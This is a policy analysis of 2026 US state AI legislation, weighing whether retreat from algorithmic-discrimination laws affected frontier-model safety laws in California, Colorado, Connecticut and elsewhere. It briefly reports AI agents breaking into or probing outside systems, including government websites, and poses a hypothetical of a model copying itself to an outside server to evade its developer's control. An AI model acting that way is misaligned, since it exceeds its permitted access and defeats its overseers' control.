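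A bill that covers only a few companies can still face strong opposition. A handful of rich companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than thousands of employers, as the fight over SB 1047 showed. A frontier law is politically easy to pass only if some of those companies accept it. Anthropic did in California, and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after opposing similar bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by a group that lobbies for start-ups.

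### The contrast effect

People often judge a proposal against the one they saw before it, so a demanding bill can make a modest one look reasonable. This *contrast effect* could help explain SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, fines could have reached $10 million and then $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Assembly's privacy committee called SB 53 "very light-touch".

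However, both of those are frontier bills. Backlash against harm-based rules can help frontier laws only if the contrast works across subjects, so that a law on hiring software makes a law on frontier models look mild. That is possible, since a busy legislator sees both as AI regulation, but the history of SB 53 doesn't show it.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested a related idea on protest movements. A *radical flank* is a group with more extreme aims or methods than the rest of its movement. It might make moderates look reasonable by contrast. It might also discredit the whole movement, which is roughly what the spillover claim predicts for AI rules.

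In the first experiment, 1,116 people recruited online, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about an animal rights group. The researchers varied the group's aims and methods independently. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused streets and meat trucks with blood and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group and rated it. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate groups, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance.

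Reading about radical methods slightly raised people's support for moderate groups. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had first read about radical methods, compared with 5.01 among those who had read about peaceful ones. In the climate experiment, the corresponding averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Each gap is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. People's stated willingness to attend the moderate climate group's events or sign its petitions was also higher after reading about radical methods, at 53.1 compared with 48.9. The effect did not depend on political party.

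Radical aims, by contrast, did not increase support for the moderates in either experiment. This weakens the case for applying the results to legislation, because a bill with heavy duties is much more like a radical aim than like throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees, as the radicals did in the climate experiment.

The setting also differs from a legislature. Participants didn't have to worry about donors, party leaders or a veto. They also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledged probably favored contrast. With more time in between, dislike of the radicals might have made people like the moderates less. Legislators often consider a discrimination bill and a frontier bill a session or more apart. Simpson and colleagues also suggested that opponents could cancel or reverse the benefit by persuading people that the two groups were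 closely aligned, and business lobbies have similarly linked Colorado's law with the frontier bills.

Two later experiments by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reported in *The Radical Flank*, gave mixed results. One involved 485 people and concerned a British university's catering, and the other involved 455 people and concerned fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in one experiment, but only reduced support for the radicals in the other.

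So the psychology does little to support the substitution claim. Bargaining may be a better explanation. Few members of an employers' lobby would have to comply with a frontier law, so the lobby has reason to accept one if that stops a bill that would burden thousands of them. This works even if legislators don't find the frontier law more appealing by comparison, as long as the lobby stops opposing it.

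### Reports of a shift

Several observers describe state lawmakers moving from broad rules to narrow ones. The best-known account is a June 2026 Associated Press story, which ABC News carried as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). It reported that lawmakers had stepped back from wide-ranging bills, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them as too onerous. The lawmakers were now "returning with legislation that is more targeted". One of the story's main examples was Illinois's frontier bill, which was then awaiting the governor's signature.

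This comes close to the substitution claim, but the story applied "targeted" not only to frontier laws but also to laws on chatbots that talk to children and AI that employers use. Its link for the earlier vetoes leads to a report on Newsom's rejection of California's AI safety measures, so its "wider-ranging" bills seem to include SB 1047. A move from SB 1047 to SB 53 is a retreat within frontier regulation, which can be explained without a backlash against discrimination rules.

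In October 2025, MultiState called SB 53 a "policy pivot" from AI users to developers. That wording is closer to the claim, but the failed effort MultiState mentioned was again California's frontier bill from the previous year. Engine wrote in its review of the 2026 sessions that broad frameworks had lost ground and that "in their place, lawmakers turned toward narrower rules aimed at specific products and uses". Frontier laws were one of several groups in that review.

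### Other cheap substitutes

The main objection to the substitution claim is that a lawmaker who gives up on a broad bill has many easy ways to look active, and a frontier law is only one of them. The simplest is a weaker version of the same bill. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) described states moving from bias audits to notices, so that an employer has to tell people about an AI tool but doesn't have to test it for discrimination. Legislators who choose this keep their subject and most of their allies. The sponsor of Colorado's new law, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, could still say that it protected consumers while "not being onerous" for business.

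Legislators can also restrict deepfakes, limit insurers' use of AI to deny claims, or order a study, which costs almost nothing. Engine counted at least a dozen chatbot laws in 2026, far more than in any other category. These subjects fit Mayhew's account of reelection better than frontier models do. One congressman told an interviewer that voters had noticed that an act might help people, but not that he had sponsored it. A parent can see how a chatbot rule might help a child, but few voters will ever read a frontier AI framework.

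Defenders of the substitution claim can reasonably reply that frontier laws affect almost no local businesses. A notice law still binds every local employer that uses the tools, and chatbot laws can be hard on small companies, as Engine complained. Frontier laws are also easy to copy. Once California had a text the largest developers could accept, New York amended its bill to match it closely, and a company that already publishes a framework for one state can reuse much of it in the next. A third state's law would therefore create little new work for anyone.

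That reply explains why a retreating lawmaker would consider a frontier law, but not why they would prefer it to a study or a deepfake law, which are just as easy on local employers. A more believable claim is that retreat makes a frontier law somewhat more likely, especially in a state where someone has already drafted one.

### Timing, sponsors and stated reasons

If lawmakers use frontier laws as substitutes, a frontier bill should start to move after a state drops or weakens its harm-based rule, in the same session or the next one. If the bill already had strong support before the retreat, the retreat explains little of its progress. The fair test is within a single state, unless a lawmaker cites another state's experience. Since 2025 there has nearly always been a recent retreat somewhere in the country, so if Colorado's troubles could count as the reason for a law in New York, the claim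 would be almost impossible to disprove.

If the argument is right, some of the same people should also be involved in both the retreat and the frontier laws. The sponsor of a failed discrimination bill might sponsor a frontier bill, or a governor who demanded lighter rules for employers might sign one. Newsom appears to fit this pattern, since he pressed the privacy agency for lighter rules before he signed SB 53. If frontier bills come instead from legislators who have long worked on catastrophic risk, backed by the same advocacy groups each time, the retreat probably contributed less to those bills.

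Politicians' stated reasons are harder to use as evidence, because few will admit that they passed a law to have something to show. Praise for a "balanced" law that protects innovation is too common to be good evidence. It would be far stronger evidence if negotiation records showed that lawmakers added frontier clauses to a bill as they removed discrimination duties, or if a sponsor presented the frontier law as a replacement for the failed one.

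If this argument is right, states that retreated should also pass frontier laws more often than similar states that never tried a broad harm-based rule, and those laws should cost developers little. Legislators who only want to show that they acted have little reason to add costs that developers will resist. Illinois is hard to square with the prediction about costs, since its legislators added mandatory outside audits and the bill still drew nearly unanimous support, according to the Associated Press story.

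## The argument that the two kinds of rule have separate causes

On the separate-causes view, the backlash has little effect on whether frontier laws pass, contrary to the spillover and substitution claims. On this view, a frontier law passes if a committed legislator sponsors it and the largest developers can tolerate it. It is more likely to pass where AI companies are important locally, or after an alarming event. A state that meets these conditions would pass the law whether or not it had just repealed a discrimination law.

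### Sponsors, developers and local companies

California's two best-known frontier AI bills came from one legislator. CSIS recounts that Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and, after its veto, SB 53. He returned to the subject a year after losing on it, so he didn't need Colorado's troubles as a reason to act.

The evidence that developers' consent matters is better. CSIS compared six state frontier bills and concluded that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. For example, SB 1047 had a "kill switch" provision for fully shutting down a model, which none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has. New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois's audit requirement is the exception to this pattern.

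The presence of AI companies explains less. It gives a state a reason to legislate, but it also gives the companies more influence there. Illinois has a frontier law, although none of the best-known developers is headquartered there.

With this many possible causes, one will fit almost any law after the fact. A better test is what legislators across the country did in 2026, when the retreat from discrimination rules had gone furthest.

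### What state legislatures passed in 2026

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reported that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year by July 1, according to New York University's Center on Technology Policy. States had also enacted 28 separate laws on data centers. By the same point in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121 AI laws, so the number of laws fell by about a tenth and the number of states by about a quarter.

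Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. If that freed legislators' attention, very little of it went to frontier models. No state had enacted a new frontier transparency law by July 1. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, but it was not yet law, and Connecticut had enacted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model.

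Bills on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend or partner, did much better. Legislators introduced more than 100 and enacted 14. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in six of the states that acted, and Republicans controlled all three in the other eight. A year earlier, only California and New York had passed such laws. Most of the new laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human and address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

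States, including Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington, also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. The data center laws included an Oklahoma act meant to keep other electricity customers from paying the cost of serving these sites.

Early in the session, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, published for an association of privacy professionals, that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols". They also listed frontier bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and one of those in Illinois, included duties to protect children, such as publishing a child protection plan. Their sponsors may have hoped that including child safety, the more popular cause, would win the bills more support.

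Laws on chatbots and insurers are also harm-based rules, since they deal with what AI does now to children and patients. Legislators gave up on one broad kind of harm-based rule but kept passing narrower ones. This fits neither of the other claims well. A general backlash against AI regulation should have hurt the chatbot bills too, and legislators who wanted an easy way to look active mostly chose something other than a frontier law.

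President Trump's December 2025 order called for preempting state AI laws but exempted some categories, including child safety and data center infrastructure. Brennen thought the exemptions could have steered state legislators toward those two subjects, though both would have drawn attention anyway.

The effect of the order's threat to withhold federal broadband money is harder to detect in the figures. States without a new AI law had an average of $920.9 million in such funding, compared with $742.2 million for states that had passed one, which could suggest that states with more to lose held back. But the first group included California, which had not yet acted, and moving it to the second group reverses the gap.

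California's September laws mostly followed the national pattern. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Governor Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety and seven on data centers. He also signed an act that bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. Two other acts, on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, could become useful for frontier rules. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier laws.

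The New York University center publishes its full-year count each December, so the July figures are provisional. Totals also depend heavily on what a tracker includes. The center counted 159 AI laws for all of 2025, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 20, because it followed only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. By either count, frontier laws are a very small share.

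### Mythos and the June 2026 order

A frontier rule may also come about simply because a new model frightens people in power. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model only to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. It warned that the model might be able to power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

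The White House had spent months attacking state AI laws. It then began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that such models should be released "after they've been proven safe". Some officials publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's control of medicines.

The resulting order was much weaker. In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then abruptly canceled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order with a shorter testing window. It allows up to 30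 days of government access before a developer gives a model to other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer the government early access to these models. The order says it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval before release.

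Ten days later, according to CSIS, the government issued a mandatory export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

These events are good evidence for the separate-causes view. Trump's hostility to laws like Colorado's did not stop the administration from acting on frontier models, although a strong version of the spillover claim predicts that it would have. The administration also was not looking for a substitute for a harm-based rule that it had wanted and lost. The order doesn't name Mythos, but Claims Journal's *Trump Administration to Ask AI Firms to Voluntarily Submit Models* (2026) also tied the order to fears about that model.

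But Mythos explains only some of the frontier legislation. California and New York passed their frontier laws in 2025, before the model appeared, and Illinois legislators were already considering frontier bills early in the 2026 session. Mythos could have helped one of those bills advance, but it wasn't the reason they were introduced.

A larger scare came in September 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites, and a researcher who resigned from Anthropic accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Lau and colleagues note that Republican senators had meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Twice in one year, alarm put frontier models on the federal agenda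 but led mainly to a voluntary scheme, so alarm alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a law.

### What the public wants

Support for regulation grew while states were dropping their discrimination rules. In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This counts against any version of the spillover claim in which voters turn against AI rules. But the claim's proponents were mostly worried about companies and politicians, whose reactions the poll did not measure.

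Opinion also varies too little from place to place to explain where frontier laws pass. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on an October survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California. In the survey, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 73 percent in the South and 80 percent in the West. Most Republicans agreed, though at a lower rate than Democrats (68 percent versus 86 percent).

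People don't seem to want one kind of rule at the expense of the other. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people in late September, about eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to protect workers and to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll from the same week, 73 percent were concerned about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, a Quinnipiac dean said in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

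More people worry about AI's effect on jobs than about losing control of it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in October, 84 percent called AI a threat to American workers and 62 percent feared that it could get out of control and endanger humanity, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in message tests that concern about AI rose when people read about jobs, relationships and mental health. They also reported that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting engagement. This may be partly why chatbot laws spread so much faster than frontier laws.

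All these polls except the message tests were taken after weeks of frightening news, and Navigator found that AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy. A legislator can learn from these polls that voters want something done about AI, but not much about what they want done.

### Is attention zero-sum?

The other two claims usually rest on the assumption that willingness to regulate AI is limited. Under the substitution claim, a legislature that drops a discrimination bill has more time and effort for a frontier bill. Under the spillover claim, a bad discrimination law uses up legislators' patience with all AI rules, although it could also hurt those rules just by giving AI regulation a bad reputation.

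*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence on whether worrying about one AI risk makes people worry less about others. Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group read nothing, and each of the other groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. All participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact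 would be.

The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the average rating. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had none, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
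| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously and mostly did not change their view of immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly raised concern about immediate harms, which fits the argument in the blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

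One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is therefore safer than the claim in their title.

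Even a clean result would be weak evidence about legislatures. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a committee has a limited number of hearings and most sessions end on a fixed date. The experiments also measured opinions right after participants saw a few headlines, and they tested whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out concern about present harms. The question here is closer to the reverse, whether the politics of present harms affects catastrophic-risk rules. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the findings don't settle questions about institutional agendas and regulatory attention.

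State law counts are a rough check on whether AI bills crowd each other out. The total stayed fairly close to the previous year's while the subjects changed, as one would expect if legislatures had a fixed capacity for AI laws. But California passed laws on children, data centers, workplaces and AI evaluators within one month. Crowding out is more plausible in a state with a short session, though a frontier bill there has to compete with chatbot bills as well as discrimination bills.

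### Replies from the other two sides

Defenders of the spillover claim can say that they predicted the small number of frontier laws. Frontier bills were pending in at least six states early in 2026, and by July only Illinois was close to enacting one. Defenders can also deny that the causes are separate. The December 2025 order, which singled out Colorado's act, may have pushed legislators toward the subjects the order exempted. If so, Colorado's law hurt frontier bills in other states through the federal order. This is a good reply, but it depends on the administration needing Colorado's law as a reason for the order, and Brennen describes the administration as having consistently opposed state frontier rules.

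Supporters of the substitution claim can object that a low number of laws doesn't show that legislators lack interest, because California's law already covers most of the large American developers and a second or third state's law adds little. They can also accept every cause the other side lists. A determined sponsor and willing developers explain why a frontier bill was ready, but legislative leaders may have chosen to pass it that year because of the retreat from a discrimination bill.

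That is possible in Illinois but less plausible in Connecticut. After Connecticut's legislators scaled back their own broad bill, they could have copied California's and New York's texts, but they took only the whistleblower protections.

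## What states that gave up broad harm rules did next

Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas each enacted or seriously considered a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, then backed away from it. These states are a natural place to check whether the backlash helps or hurts catastrophic-risk rules. By October 2026 none of the four had a frontier transparency law, though Connecticut had adopted one part of California's.

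| State | What the state gave up | What came next | Catastrophic-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | SB 24-205, enacted in 2024 and replaced in May 2026 | SB 26-189, a lighter law on automated decisions | none |
| Connecticut | SB 2, which failed in 2024 and again in 2025 | SB 5 of 2026, on chatbots, social media, hiring tools and more | whistleblower protections only |
| Virginia | HB 2094, which the governor vetoed in March 2025 | HB 797 of 2026, on a study of independent verification | none |
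| Texas | HB 1709, which its sponsor replaced in March 2025 | HB 149, under which discrimination claims require intent | none |

### Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, never took effect. Legislators tried to amend it in their early 2025 regular session but could not agree. Governor Polis called a special session that August to settle the matter before the act's February 2026 start date, but similar objections stalled every bill, according to Arnold & Porter. Days before the session closed, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original act, proposed moving the start date to June 30, 2026. Legislators agreed to the delay and did not change the act's duties.

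Polis then convened a working group to negotiate a replacement. Its members included technology companies and other businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. Most of them either use AI on people or speak for people it affects, so they had good reason to argue about notices and impact assessments but little reason to bring up frontier models.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the act. It claimed that parts of the act, particularly the requirements on algorithmic discrimination, violated the First Amendment and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that regretted the retreat. The Justice Department intervened in the case that month. The suit led to a stay of enforcement, but only because legislators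 were likely to replace the act, so no court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

Colorado legislators had been trying to soften the act for more than a year when xAI sued, and the working group had existed for about six months, so the lawsuit can't have started the state's retreat. The suit and the December 2025 executive order that singled out the act may both have made a deal more urgent.

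Colorado legislators passed SB 26-189 in May with "broad bipartisan support", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and Governor Polis signed it on May 14. The table shows what changed.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing discrimination laws apply |
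| Risk program, impact assessments and annual reviews | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Kept |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Correct data and appeal, with human review where feasible | Request and correct data, and get human review in some cases |
| What developers must give deployers | Included discrimination risks and data governance | Intended uses, types of training data, limitations and instructions |
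| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix a violation |
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The new act is broader than the old one in one respect, because it covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output. That can include a scoring formula that few people would call AI. But the technology must "materially influence" a decision, and the act exempts many uses, including advertising, fraud prevention and cybersecurity. It also no longer covers legal services.

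Developers got more protection from liability. If a deployer uses a tool in a way its developer did not intend and the result is discriminatory, the developer is not liable. When both are at fault, the act divides responsibility between them. A contract cannot make either one pay for the other's discrimination.

Rodriguez told CBS News that the 2024 act had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time". He also sponsored the act's replacement, which swapped the broad harm-based rule for a less burdensome one and kept the same attorney general to enforce it.

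No frontier law followed in Colorado. In 2025, legislators had considered a related bill, HB25-1212, to protect workers at AI developers who reported public safety risks. It failed while SB 24-205 was still law. That failure would support the spillover claim only if legislators rejected the bill because of their trouble with SB 24-205, and bills fail for many other reasons.

Colorado's record so far counts against the substitution claim. After postponing the act in August 2025, legislators had the full 2026 session to pass a frontier law in its place, but they spent their effort on SB 26-189. Supporters of the claim can answer that the real retreat came only at the end of that session. The next regular session starts in January 2027, so nobody yet knows what Colorado legislators will do once the original act is gone.

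Colorado supports the spillover claim better, since discrimination rules caused the most trouble there and it has no frontier law. However, on the day Governor Polis signed the discrimination law, SB 24-205, he asked Congress to override state AI laws. His view gives legislators a reason not to pursue a frontier bill, whatever happened to the discrimination law. If a frontier bill does well after term limits remove Polis from office in January 2027, that would suggest he was a bigger obstacle than the backlash.

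### Connecticut before 2026

Connecticut is the best case for the substitution claim. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, failed twice to pass a broad discrimination bill, then passed a law that included a section on frontier AI. Pluribus News' *Conn. Sen. James Maroney, on the challenge of passing AI regulation* (2025) noted that he had also helped create the multistate working group behind many of the discrimination bills.

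Maroney's first attempt, SB 2 of 2024, would have required developers of general-purpose models to build in safeguards against generating illegal content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Connecticut Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence (SB 2) including Content Moderation Regulation*, which describes the bill as introduced. The bill also proposed a task force to recommend how to regulate such models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*. The Senate passed it in April 2024, but it never became law. Illegal images and text are a present harm that small models can produce as well as large ones, so the bill was not an early frontier rule.

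The 2025 version, also numbered SB 2, was close to Colorado's act. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), the bill imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers, deployers and "integrators", meaning companies that build someone else's high-risk system into their own product. Deployers had to run risk programs and complete impact assessments. A developer had to notify the attorney general if its system had probably discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers. Developers of general-purpose models had to give deployers the documents needed for impact assessments. No section dealt with catastrophic risk.

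On May 14, 2025, the state Senate passed the bill after removing most of this. The amendment deleted the duty of reasonable care, the rules for developers and integrators, and the section on general-purpose models, according to a second analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. Deployers would still have to tell people when a high-risk system would help make an important decision about them, and give reasons and a chance to appeal if the decision went against them.

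In the same amendment, senators added notices to the state about AI-related layoffs, literacy programs for schools, and a plan for an "AI safety institute". The institute was to develop standards for applying AI safely, with shared data sets and tools for detecting bias, so it was not a frontier measure despite its name.

This episode is fairly clean evidence against the substitution claim. Legislators had just stripped a broad bill and were looking for other things to put in it, but they did not add a frontier rule. One possible reason is that no state had yet enacted one. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the following month, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

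Even the weaker bill failed. In *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025), the Connecticut Business and Industry Association, the state's main employers' group, complained that the amendment had also removed most of the exemptions, so the disclosure rules would now apply to almost every business. Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, and the House declined to vote on it. Lamont, a Democrat, had long worried that regulation would hurt businesses and innovation in the state, according to CT Mirror (2026).

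### What Connecticut's SB 5 requires of frontier developers

Maroney tried again in 2026 with SB 5, and this time struck a deal with Lamont. The Senate passed the bill on April 21 by 32 votes to 4 and the House on May 1 by 131 to 17. It became law on May 27.

Published accounts differ on how far SB 5 regulates frontier developers. In April, CT Mirror (2026) described it as a proposal that "regulates developers of 'frontier' AI models". The law firm Hunton (2026) put the relevant provisions under the heading "Frontier Model Governance" and wrote of "more robust governance obligations" for the largest developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* concluded that SB 5 borrows the language of frontier laws but protects only employees who report serious risks.

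The text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) settles the matter in favor of the narrower reading. The frontier section takes up about five of the act's 74 pages. It uses California's computing and revenue thresholds to define frontier developers and large frontier developers, who have these duties:

- A frontier developer may not have a policy or contract that allows it to punish an employee for whistleblowing that state law already protects. Nor may it allow retaliation against staff who work on serious risks if they reasonably believe that an issue they reported shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.
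- A frontier developer must tell those staff about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.
- By January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must set up a channel through which those staff can report such dangers anonymously. It must give them reasonable updates on the investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out anyone whom a report accuses.

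The act's closest thing to a governance duty is the quarterly reports to directors, which deal only with what employees report. A company can comply without publishing a safety framework, testing a model or telling the state about an accident. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A court order to stop a violation would hurt more, particularly because the act doesn't let courts suspend such an order during an appeal.

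Even as a whistleblower law, Connecticut's is a little weaker than California's. California requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who file reports, while Connecticut requires only "reasonable" updates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) mistakenly attributed the monthly requirement to Connecticut.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also shorter. It follows California's but leaves out models that evade the control of their developer or user. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer discovers that a model has copied itself to an outside server. In Connecticut, the engineer's report would fall under the catastrophic-risk provision only if it also pointed to a danger such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon. (The state's general whistleblower law might still protect the engineer if the developer had broken a law.)

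SB 5 also sets up a pilot program in which the state may approve up to five outside organizations to verify that companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. The pilot could eventually matter for frontier models, but it will mostly concern other things for now because the state has hardly any law on frontier models.

### Why Connecticut added a frontier section

The frontier section was already in the bill before Lamont and Maroney's deal in April 2026, which looks like the point when legislators might have added it while bargaining away duties on employers. The substitution claim would be much stronger if they had done so. At the public hearing on March 4, a group of universities asked the committee to narrow the definition of "frontier developer" so that it would not cover academic researchers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026).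 The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), dated April 2, describes the section in nearly the same terms as the final version.

As Lamont's part of the deal, legislators added parts of two of his own bills, which dealt with children's use of social media, chatbots, and a "regulatory sandbox" where companies could test products under lighter rules. CT Mirror took this as a sign that he was now willing to tie the fate of his legislation to Maroney's. Child safety came closest to replacing the old discrimination duties as the political center of the bill.

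The more important change came between May 2025 and March 2026, when Maroney's bill lost its remaining rules on lending, housing and other fields, kept a narrower set on employment, and gained the frontier section. The substitution claim predicts this timing, and the same senator was responsible for both the retreat and the frontier rule. But California and New York also passed their frontier laws in those months. Maroney could have copied California's definitions because he needed something to replace SB 2 or because a tested text had become available, and the dates fit both explanations.

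The politicians' stated reasons give the substitution claim little support. The committee's report made an argument about the risk itself, explaining that frontier models could "assist bad actors who intend to cause catastrophic damage" and that employees should be able to report danger without fear of retaliation. When the Senate passed the bill, Maroney spoke of protecting children and seniors from chatbots and of no longer waiting for Washington, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026). Lamont's spokesperson mentioned children's mental health and workers' fear of discrimination or displacement. Neither cited the frontier section as a reason to support the bill.

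Some legislators did want to be seen acting. Christie Carpino, a Republican representative, said she could not "vote no and hope that ignoring AI and social media" would improve the state. Another Republican, Bill Buckbee, said of the rules for minors that "it feels more like theater". The substitution claim assumes this motive. In Connecticut, however, the rules on chatbots and social media did most to satisfy it, and legislators could have dropped the frontier section from the bill without most voters noticing.

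SB 5 was only a partial retreat from harm-based regulation. Employers must disclose their use of automated hiring tools, and they can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software. A court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test even though the law doesn't require it. State agencies must complete impact assessments for AI systems they acquire, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), which describes the amended bill. The frontier section was one of many additions in a 39-section law that still covered discrimination.

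### Did Connecticut's business groups turn on the frontier section?

Connecticut is evidence against the spillover claim. Its legislature passed a bill combining frontier rules with employment rules by wide margins in both chambers, even though earlier efforts to regulate AI had met two defeats and a veto threat. If the claim were right, those setbacks should have made legislators wary of AI regulation and the combined bill easy to defeat. Several House Republicans said the bill had addressed their worries about small businesses.

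The frontier section caused so little trouble because most complaints in the business testimony concerned duties on deployers, which Maroney could reduce without changing that section. At the hearing, CBIA said existing law already protected employees from discriminatory decisions and listed the costs that new rules would impose. The state's restaurant association described what the bill might do to a small bistro. Staffing agencies, private colleges and a telecommunications group also objected to the employment provisions.

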